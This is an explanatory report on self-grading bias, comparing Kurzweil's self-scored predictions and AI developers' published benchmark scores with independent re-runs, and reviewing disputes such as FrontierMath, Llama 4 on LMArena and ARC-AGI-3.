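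The volunteers were not entirely neutral either. They chose to take part, they knew whose predictions they were marking, and some may have wanted to see a famous futurist fail. The two groups also differed by 12 percentage points in the share of predictions they called correct. But Kurzweil's own figure was 44 points higher than the more generous group's, so ordinary disagreement between outsiders is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

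Not all of that 44-point gap is resolver bias. Forecasters know what they meant, and may read their own vague sentences generously even when they have nothing to gain. Asking them to mark both their own predictions and a rival's equally vague ones would help separate this from the effect of a stake. Forecasters who are generous only to themselves are biased rather than lenient in general. A reader commenting on Armstrong's results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's defence of each prediction and seeing how many changed their ratings, which would help show how much of the gap came from ignorance of the technology.

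Other outsiders reached conclusions closer to the volunteers' than to Kurzweil's. The New Atlantis reports that the Forbes writer Alex Knapp found most of the predictions for 2009 wrong. Before recruiting anyone, Armstrong rated ten randomly chosen predictions and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the book as one of five case studies.

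### Easy predictions and selected cases

A success rate also depends on how hard the predictions were. One of Armstrong's volunteers complained that the list treated two linked claims as separate predictions. One was that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and the other was that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first false and the second true. A forecaster who gets three out of ten bold predictions right scores 30%, but adding ten safe ones that all come true raises the score to 65%. Forecasters who mark their own work can raise their scores this way even if they judge every prediction correctly.

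Armstrong argued that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were specific claims rather than yes/no questions. Other readers asked how anyone would calculate the chance rate. A more useful comparison would be with other people's forecasts of the same events, made at the same time. Without one, a high or low score may reflect how easy or ambitious the predictions were.

Kurzweil's case is also unrepresentative. People checked his score because he was famous and the score was remarkably high. Even Kurzweil marked three of his predictions wrong and gave himself only partial credit on 17. His case is good evidence that self-grading can produce a very different score from outside grading, but poor evidence of how often it does.

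Alternatively, someone else can track the predictions from the start. Metaculus keeps pages that list public figures' predictions beside related questions, which its administrators resolve. The forecaster no longer does the grading, but the linked question may not match the original claim. For example, Metaculus says it could link Joe Biden's stated plan to run for re-election in 2024 to a question on whether he would be the Democratic nominee. Biden did run, but he withdrew before the nomination, so the two had different answers.

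## Developers' benchmark scores compared with independent re-runs

A developer that publishes a score for its own model is grading its own work, as Kurzweil did, but an outsider can check the score by running the same test on the same model. If developers tend to inflate their scores, first-party scores should be higher on average than third-party scores. They appear to be higher, by about one percentage point in a small comparison on one test and by five points in a larger comparison on 15 tests. Neither comparison can show how much of the gap the developers' stake caused.

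### Eight models on GPQA-Diamond

Epoch AI compared developers' scores with its own on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. For each developer, it chose the best-performing model among those it had also tested.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Epoch AI's standard error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 |
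| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 |

None of the eight gaps is statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. But testing each model separately can detect only large exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, a developer's score would have to be about four to six points too high for the difference to be significant.

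Averaging the gaps gives a more sensitive test. They add up to 5.3 points, so the mean is about 0.7. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight:

√58.5 / 8 ≈ 1.0 point

The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 2.5 points, so developers could be overstating their scores by two points on average.

One of the eight scores doesn't belong in the calculation. Mistral had not published a GPQA result for its model, so Epoch AI used another outside tester's score that the company had endorsed. Without that score, the mean gap is 1.1 points, with the same standard error and an interval from −0.9 to 3.1.

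These standard errors are probably too large for this purpose. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, and with that many runs, random variation between runs should add less than one point of error. Most of the two to three points must come from the luck of which 198 questions are in the test, and that luck affects the developer and Epoch AI equally. The seven self-reported gaps do vary less than the standard errors imply, with a standard deviation of only 1.0 point. Calculating the uncertainty from that variation instead gives an interval of 0.2 to 2.1 points, and the average gap becomes statistically significant. (With Mistral included, it does not.)

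A gap of one point is about what theory predicts if developers rerun a test only when the first score disappoints them, but it could also come from Epoch AI's settings. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also ran GPQA and scored two of the models higher than their developers did, with GPT-5 at 86.9% and DeepSeek R1 at 72.6%. Using CAISI's scores instead of Epoch AI's would change those models' gaps to −1.2 and −1.1 points.

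The average gap also depends on which models are included. In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, plus or minus three points. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings, but could not identify which ones because testers often don't report their prompt and temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are). That model isn't in the comparison, which includes only one model per developer. Including its 10-point gap with the seven others for self-reported scores would double the average to 2.3 points.

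### 194 pairs of scores on 15 tests

Donahue (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Close, But How Close?* as a fellow of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. It matched developers' scores with outside scores in 194 cases across 15 benchmarks. According to SPAR, the developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

The scores came from three public databases. Artificial Analysis tests models itself, LLM Stats collects the scores that developers announce, and Epoch AI's database contains both kinds. The databases often use different names for the same model, so a language model matched the names. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that the language model first grouped the names of developers, then the names of each developer's models, and gave every match a confidence score between 0 and 1. If that confidence score was below 0.85,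 the language model repeated the task three times, and the match counted only if all three answers agreed. It matched benchmark names the same way.

The study then graded each pair by whether the two scores came from the same model, benchmark version and test method. A Gold pair matches on all three, a Silver pair is uncertain on one, and a Bronze pair is known to use different methods. The average gap for Gold pairs alone would be the best estimate of how much developers exaggerate, because the difference in method could explain the whole gap in a Bronze pair.

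Matching errors could also inflate the average. Developers usually advertise a model's strongest setting, so a careless match is likely to pair that score with an outsider's score for a weaker setting. If this happened in a tenth of the pairs and added 20 points each time, it would raise the average by two points. Repeating a match three times may not catch the error, because the same language model can repeat its mistake. Some errors would instead hide a gap. If a developer's score in Epoch AI's database were mistaken for a third-party score, that pair would show no gap. SPAR lists the reliance on a single language model as a limitation, and mentions an audit that found 27 problems with the method, including a bias towards reasoning models and arbitrary thresholds for outliers.

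The study's web pages are also inconsistent. The home page lists 447 models and 291 benchmarks, while the project page lists 449 and 350. The methodology page describes a pair of scores 0.2 points apart as "typical", although the average gap is 25 times as large. These inconsistencies call for some caution, although the pages that give the main result agree on it.

Donahue found no significant difference between US and Chinese developers. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, is 0.29 on SPAR's home page and 0.13 in Donahue's project description. Both are too high to support the idea that Chinese developers exaggerate more. The comparison can't show whether a stake in the result inflates scores, since both groups have one.

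### How both results could be right

The interval for Epoch AI's comparison excludes an average gap of five points on GPQA-Diamond, but Donahue's figure also covers 14 other benchmarks. If each benchmark supplied about 13 of the 194 pairs and the gap on GPQA-Diamond was 0.7 points, an average gap of 5.3 points on the others would be enough to produce Donahue's result.

Larger gaps are plausible on other tests. GPQA-Diamond consists of fixed questions with four possible answers, so testers can vary little besides the prompt and a few settings. Epoch AI notes that the prompt has little effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests of this kind. Testers have many more choices in agentic tests, where a model works through a task using tools such as a code editor. Larger gaps on agentic tests would fit the theory that bias grows with discretion, but honest testers' methods would also differ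 more when they have more discretion.

A few very large gaps could also produce a high average. SPAR describes the distribution as skewed towards over-reporting. If four-fifths of the pairs had an average gap of one point and the rest an average of 21, the average across all pairs would be 5.0, yet most scores would still be close to the independent results. Epoch AI's eight models could easily all belong to the group with small gaps. All eight were their developers' flagship models, which many people test, so an exaggerated score would be embarrassing.

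Isolating the effect of a developer's stake requires knowing how much two testers' scores differ when neither has one. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared database of test results, provides a small example. Its researchers reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford University, and compared their results with the official ones question by question. The results still differed for reasons unrelated to a developer's stake. On a reasoning test, the official record for one model consisted of empty answers, which scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. On another benchmark, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same procedure.

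### How often anyone else reports a score

Outsiders check very few scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results for 5,816 models, mostly from *Every Eval Ever*. As of June 2026, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party, leaving about 900 where scores from different parties could be compared.

On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the 401 models had results only from outsiders, 1.5% had results only from developers, and 3% (12 models) had both. So 98.2% is not the share of scores that are unchecked claims by developers. Scores that only the developer has reported are more common for agentic tests (15.1%), where the choice of harness matters most, than for safety tests (0.8%).

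Organisations that reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark often disagreed on the score. In 94 of 181 such cases (51.9%), their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is five points on a test marked out of 100. Reuel and colleagues also give a much lower figure, 7.2%, for the share of model–benchmark combinations with a disagreement of that size. That share is out of the roughly 900 combinations with more than one reporter, most of which apparently had no scores on a common metric to compare.

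Neither figure shows who reported the higher score, so they are not evidence that developers exaggerate. Some of the disagreements are between organisations that did not develop the model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, while the research organisation Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones. For GPT-5 on MATH-500, a mathematics test, the lowest score was 84.7% from LLM Stats, which collects developers' figures, and the highest was 98.9% from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. If the lower figure came from OpenAI, GPT-5's developer, then OpenAI reported a lower score than an independent tester did, which is the opposite of what people usually suspect.

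Some of these differences may not be real. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of the benchmark names that their software had matched, 77.4% of the matches were correct, so some groups probably combine different tests. Chance alone can also produce differences above the five-point threshold. If two testers each run a model once on 198 questions, and it has an independent 77% chance of answering each one correctly, their scores will differ by more than five points about 24% of the time.

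When a developer's score differs from a third party's, usually nobody can trace the cause because too few of the test settings are on record. For 180 combinations with both kinds of score, the database recorded none of the basic settings, such as temperature and maximum answer length, for the developers' scores and 16.6% of them for the third-party scores. Developers may have disclosed some settings that nobody copied into the database.

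Developers' reports seldom include outside tests. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, which anyone can download. Eight included a third-party evaluation, including two of the 12 reports from 2025 and 2026. Language models classified the reports and no human has checked the results, but the two models that classified every report agreed on this item in 93% of cases. Outsiders may also have tested models from the other 32 reports after those reports came out.

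Developers copied at least some of their competitors' scores from elsewhere in 22 of the 40 reports, and reran all the competing models under one setup in only eight. A developer can therefore appear ahead without inflating its own score, if it tests its model with a well-chosen harness and takes a competitor's score from a report that used a worse one. A study that compares only developers' scores for their own models will miss this.

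### What can cause a gap

Repeating a test with the developer's exact settings can distinguish some causes of a score gap from others. The table shows how an independent score would compare with the developer's if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Outsider uses its own settings | Outsider uses the developer's settings |
|---|---|---|
| A harness or prompt that suits the model | Lower | The same |
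| More computing per question | Lower | The same |
| A stronger version of the model than the public one | Lower | Lower |
| The developer published its best run | Lower | Lower |
| Faults in the outsider's equipment | Usually lower | Usually lower, until someone fixes them |
| The developer invented a higher score | Lower | Lower |
| The developer trained the model on the test | The same | The same |

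The harness can easily produce a gap of more than five points, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. According to Epoch AI, changing the harness altered GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, by up to 11%, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that its model's score on a customer service test differed by 23 points depending on which software interface connected the tester to the model.

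More computing can raise a score even on a multiple-choice test. A developer could ask the model each question five times and submit the most common answer. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, this raises its chance to at least 68%. Epoch AI looked for signs of this practice in the eight models it examined and found none. A developer's run and an independent re-run can also differ in both computing and model version, as in the dispute over OpenAI's o3 score on FrontierMath.

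Outside testers often depend on other companies to run open-weight models, and these hosts make mistakes. Epoch AI found hosts that returned empty answers, cut answers off early or refused requests because they were too busy. In its experiment, a request that kept failing counted as a wrong answer. Faults were noticeably worse for newer models, the ones independent testers most want to measure. Such errors lower third-party scores, so a developer can appear to have exaggerated a score that was correct. Developers have more reason than outsiders to find these faults, so their stake in the result can make their own scores more accurate and widen the gap between those scores and independent ones.

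Selecting a favourable result is harder to defend. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare meanings. They ran the models on 11 tasks, with about 40 reasonable prompts for each task. For most models, the published scores tended to be above the median score across these prompts. But three models from one family scored far lower on some tasks with the published prompt than with most of the alternatives.

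Kostiuk and Enevoldsen point out that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development without intending to mislead, but that this still affects comparisons. When they gave a model that had ranked fifth its best prompt for each task and left the other models' prompts alone, it rose to third. When they gave one model its best prompts and the others their worst, any of the six could come first. These were small models, so the effect may differ in size for large ones.

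Developers with more resources can also search more widely. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates two equally good systems whose developers each try a number of configurations and publish the best score. The one whose developer tries more configurations appears to win in 71% to 88% of cases. In theory, the inflation grows roughly in proportion to

√(2 ln H) / √M

where H is the number of configurations and M is the number of test questions. It rises slowly with H, so trying 1,000 configurations instead of ten increases it by only about 70%. Quadrupling the number of questions halves it. Choosing the configuration on one set of questions and measuring the score on another nearly removes the problem, leaving a bias of no more than 0.4 points in the simulations.

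Fabricated scores should be rare, because anyone with access to the model can expose them. Epoch AI's comparison supports this for well-known models, since no developer's score was far above the independent one. The evidence is weaker for models that only their developers have tested.

### Government re-tests

CAISI has re-tested several Chinese models, and its results show how a developer can publish accurate scores and still give too favourable an impression. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's GPQA-Diamond score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but on CAISI's own set it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

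Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and Claude 60%. CAISI may also have a stake, because it is a US government body comparing Chinese models with American ones. It says it committed to its benchmarks beforehand and did not choose them by their results, but it could still have favoured tests on which it expected American models to do well.

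CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports similar findings for another Chinese developer. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. Z.ai had described the model's programming ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6.

The same assessment shows how easily an honest re-run could have made Z.ai's scores look exaggerated. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for its own mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. The prompt is only an instruction to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. A tester could reasonably have used a standard prompt for every model, and would then have found a gap at least as large as Donahue's average.

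These re-runs are also less independent than they look. CAISI reproduced the developers' scores to rule out errors in its own setup. Epoch AI says testers who use outside hosts have to experiment a lot to replicate known scores. A tester who gets a much lower score than the developer will look for a fault and try again, but one who gets the same score will probably stop. This makes agreement more likely even if the developer's score is too high. A tester could avoid the problem by settling on a setup before seeing the developer's score.

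Governments also test abilities for which developers publish no results. Z.ai published none on cyberattacks or on safeguards against misuse, so CAISI had no scores from the developer to compare with its own. Britain's AI Security Institute has joined CAISI in this kind of testing, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

### Why a re-run cannot detect training on the test

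If a developer trains a model on a test's questions and answers, an outsider who repeats the test will get the same inflated score. Suppose a model would score 70% without memorising any answers, but has memorised half of them. It gets all of the memorised half right and 70% of the rest, so the developer and the outsider both measure 85%. Neither Epoch AI's comparison nor Donahue's can detect this distortion, which may be more serious than any they can measure. Developers can also train on test questions by accident, because public questions often end up in the text they collect from the internet.

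Detecting whether a model was trained on a test requires questions it has never seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both did well on GPQA-Diamond and much worse on PortBench, a private test, as one would expect if their developers had trained them on popular tests. But PortBench also tests a different skill, and the models may be worse at rewriting programs than at answering science questions. A fairer check would give several models new science questions of the same kind and difficulty as those in GPQA-Diamond. If one model's score fell by 15 points while the others' hardly changed, that would suggest its developer had trained it on the original test.

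## Case reports from AI benchmark disputes

Public disputes can explain individual scores in a way that an average gap between developers' and outsiders' scores can't, because critics look for contracts, settings and earlier versions that would otherwise stay hidden. Five disputes are documented well enough to establish who had a stake, what discretion they had, what someone with less at stake found, and whether the conclusion changed. In four of them a company stood to gain from a high score, and in the fifth sceptics ran the test.

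### FrontierMath and OpenAI's o3

In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved 25.2% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, a revised version of Epoch AI's paper thanked OpenAI for its support. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until then. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

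According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would see only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI's contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically.

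Both organisations had a stake in the score. OpenAI had a product to promote, and Epoch AI had a client that later commissioned harder problems. But OpenAI had nearly all the discretion over the 25.2% score, because it ran the test itself, chose the model and settings, and held the answers to the problems. Epoch AI had discretion over what to disclose.

OpenAI had promised, only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. A company could keep that promise and still inflate its score by using the problems to choose between versions of a model or harness. The holdout set was meant to reveal such an advantage, but it wasn't ready. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said a separate set was being kept from OpenAI, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, described the set as one "we are developing". Glazer believed OpenAI's report was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it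 yet.

Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems can expose only a large distortion. A model that scored 25% on the other 250 problems would have to score about 12% or less on the holdout set for the difference to be statistically significant.

Epoch AI published its own test of the released o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), and the model scored about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*). The 15-point difference from OpenAI's claimed 25% is too large to be chance on a test of this size, but it has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI used an updated set of problems. OpenAI had said in December that the 25% came from aggressive computing settings. The model had also changed. Candid.Technology quotes Wenda Zhou of OpenAI as saying that the company had made the released version cheaper and more useful in general.

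Independent testing by ARC Prize supports that last explanation. The released o3 also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's reasoning puzzles than the December preview had, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. If OpenAI had reached 25% only by exploiting FrontierMath's answers, there would be little reason for the model's score to fall on a different organisation's test.

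Anyone who had assumed the 25% described the model they would get to use therefore had reason to change their conclusion. Epoch AI's test couldn't settle whether OpenAI had a system that scored 25% in December, because the company never released that version. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained on the problems.

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share with errors at 42%. It corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

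If a third of the stored answers are wrong, a perfect mathematician will score about 67%. A forecast that some model would reach 80% would then fail, however good the model was. OpenAI's funding probably didn't cause these errors, since they lowered OpenAI's scores along with everyone else's. The errors could also help detect leaked answers, because a model that often gives the same wrong answers as the old answer key has probably seen it.

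### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A user asks a question, two unnamed models answer, and the user chooses the better answer. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of contests. Voters don't know whose model they are judging, but developers can still choose which model to enter.

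When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417 for the Maverick model on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed only in the small print that the tested model was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the public release. LMArena's operators then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head contests and added the public version, which ranked 32nd. They said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected developers to, and they changed the policy.

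Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. LeCun had left Meta by then and may have had his own reasons to criticise it, but insiders rarely make such admissions in these disputes. His admission and the public version's much lower rank make this the clearest of the five cases in which a stake changed a published result.

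*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went beyond one model. The site let developers test unnamed variants privately and publish only the result they liked, and the paper counted 27 such variants from Meta in the months before Llama 4. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data from the site's contests, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use this data to learn what voters prefer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so they also had a stake in the rankings.

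The operators replied that some of the paper's figures were wrong, that their published policy allowed private testing, and that any developer could ask for it. They also argued that new votes after a model's release would correct a lucky early rating.

A rough calculation supports their point about luck. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each receives 3,000 votes. The standard error of each rating is about six points, and the highest rating will on average be about 13 points too high. If that variant then collects another 27,000 votes, the overestimate shrinks to about one point, but launch-day headlines use the early rating.

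New votes don't remove the advantage of finding out which style people like. If voters prefer long, cheerful answers, a variant chosen for that style will keep winning. Its rating will accurately measure its popularity but may be a poor measure of how well the model can answer difficult questions correctly.

### Who marked the 2025 Olympiad proofs

OpenAI had three former medallists mark each of its 2025 Olympiad proofs independently and then agree on a score. Google DeepMind had the competition's coordinators, who also mark the contestants' work, judge its proofs by the official marking scheme.

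The choice mattered because both companies claimed 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that nobody could claim a medal without using the official marking scheme. Although he worked for a competitor, he was right that losing a single point would have meant silver. If strict markers have a 5% chance of deducting something from each of five essentially correct proofs, they will award all 35 points 77% of the time. Lenient markers with a 1% chance will do so 95% of the time.

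OpenAI published its proofs, so outsiders could check them, and its claim of a gold-level score has stood. No evidence suggests that the coordinators would have deducted a point. OpenAI had a conflict of interest in choosing its own markers and got the ruling it wanted, but a neutral panel would probably have ruled the same way. Using its own markers also let the company announce its result on 19 July, two days before Google DeepMind.

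Official markers graded Google DeepMind's answers, but the competition's organisers said they couldn't verify how much computing the companies had used or whether people had helped the models. Only one of the companies chose the markers, but both decided how to produce their answers.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 began in July 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC Prize's standard harness. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI was "puzzled" that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at puzzle games, and examined the model's attempts. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model lost access to both its plans and its earlier moves.

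Theory predicts this uneven checking, because a company is less likely to search for faults behind a good score. Still, the fault OpenAI found was real. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost, but ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark. He also admitted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue".

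GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in September was a legitimate score by Chollet's rule. It came from features that OpenAI's customers can use, and the run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run on the standard harness. The adapter mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, 34 percentage points higher than at maximum effort on the standard harness.

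One argument for the 62.7% score is that the standard harness puts every company on equal terms. Another is that the harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed by deciding for itself which notes to keep. A model that needs its maker's memory system has not shown that it can do this.

OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend than Astra's 99.9% score. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but not that the other models had used the standard one. When the models used the same harness, the ranking stayed the same, but Astra's lead over Opus 5 was about 33 points rather than 70.

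People can make this mistake without having a stake in the result. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in one column, also without labelling the harness.

Later results show how much depends on this choice:

| Model | Standard harness | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
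| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (public games only) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (reported by Strands Agents) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The right-hand column isn't a fair ranking, because the harnesses differ and not all the scores come from the same games. Strands Agents, which reported the 99.95% score for Opus 5, was promoting its own harness. Still, its result suggests that much of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra in OpenAI's launch table came from the software around the models.

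The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gives the 79% for Anthropic's model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Anthropic leads by almost nine points on the standard harness, but OpenAI leads by about two when each model uses its more favourable setup. The outcome of a bet on which company had the better score in November would therefore depend on the harness specified in the rules. In September, Astra would have come first on either harness.

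OpenAI also changed other figures in the launch post after publishing it. Forlini compared archived copies and found that Astra's listed hallucination rate, which measures false statements presented as fact, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the listed score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has 41 private problems, each worth 2.4 points, so the first change probably involved only four problems.

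Some changes were against OpenAI's interest. OpenAI raised two Anthropic models' scores on a medical test, and briefly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test, which made Astra's improvement look smaller. In a later version of the post, it restored the original hallucination rates, Fable 5.1's original mathematics score and Sol's original cybersecurity score. It kept other changes, including the higher medical scores for Anthropic's models and a 0.2-point increase in one of Astra's coding scores.

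OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of each model's performance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers. They also noted that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test. The reversals seem more likely to be the result of haste than of a plan, but some of the temporary figures made Astra look better on launch day, when they would attract the most attention.

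One change looks like selection of the higher score, though OpenAI disclosed the rule behind it. A draft for journalists listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's adapter score at maximum reasoning effort. The published 99.9% is the adapter score at a lower effort setting. OpenAI says in its post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the 99.9% is the best of six adapter results, which average 98.3%.

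### When sceptics ran the test

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues), which tested AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models solved easy and moderately hard puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles became complex enough. They also reasoned less as they approached that point, even though they had room to continue. Critics of AI, including Gary Marcus, cited the paper as evidence of a fundamental limit.

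Apple's stake is less obvious than OpenAI's in the other disputes. Apple was behind its rivals in AI and might have benefited from doubts about their models, but it also offered OpenAI's ChatGPT on its phones. Some of the researchers had published an earlier paper questioning whether language models really reason, so they had a public position to defend. They chose the puzzles, the limits on answer length, and the rule for what counted as a failure.

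One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and they failed if any move was illegal.

This rule can make a gradual weakness look like a sudden collapse. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently, it will solve the puzzle with eight disks 77% of the time and with ten disks 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy, it will solve it with eight disks about 8% of the time and with ten almost never. The success rate falls because more disks require more moves, which give the model more chances to make a mistake even though its accuracy on each move stays the same.

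The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. It objected that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed longer answers than the models could produce. The objection is valid for very large puzzles but doesn't explain the failures on smaller ones. A ten-disk puzzle needs about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) if each move takes ten, well below the limit of 64,000. Lawsen later said he had intended the paper as a joke and acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

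His other main objection, about the River Crossing puzzle, was more damaging. In the puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, no solution exists, but the Apple team had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) then repeated parts of the study. In River Crossing, models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions. In the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could answer in stages. Apple's conclusion about River Crossing was therefore wrong, but its finding about the Tower of Hanoi partly held up.

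The researchers' expectations may explain why nobody caught the error. The record doesn't show that their opinions caused it, since enthusiasts can also set an impossible puzzle by accident. OpenAI investigated ARC-AGI-3 because it didn't believe its model could be so bad. A researcher who expects models to fail has less reason to be suspicious when they do. An honest sceptic can therefore publish a score that is too low, just as an honest developer can publish one that is too high.

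### Evaluators that do business with AI companies

In most of these disputes, outsiders corrected the developer's account, but they often have commercial ties to the companies they test, as Epoch AI had with OpenAI. LMArena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. That year it raised $100 million from investors and started selling evaluation services to AI developers. Scale AI, which helped create Humanity's Last Exam, publishes rankings of models and sells training data to the companies that make them. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

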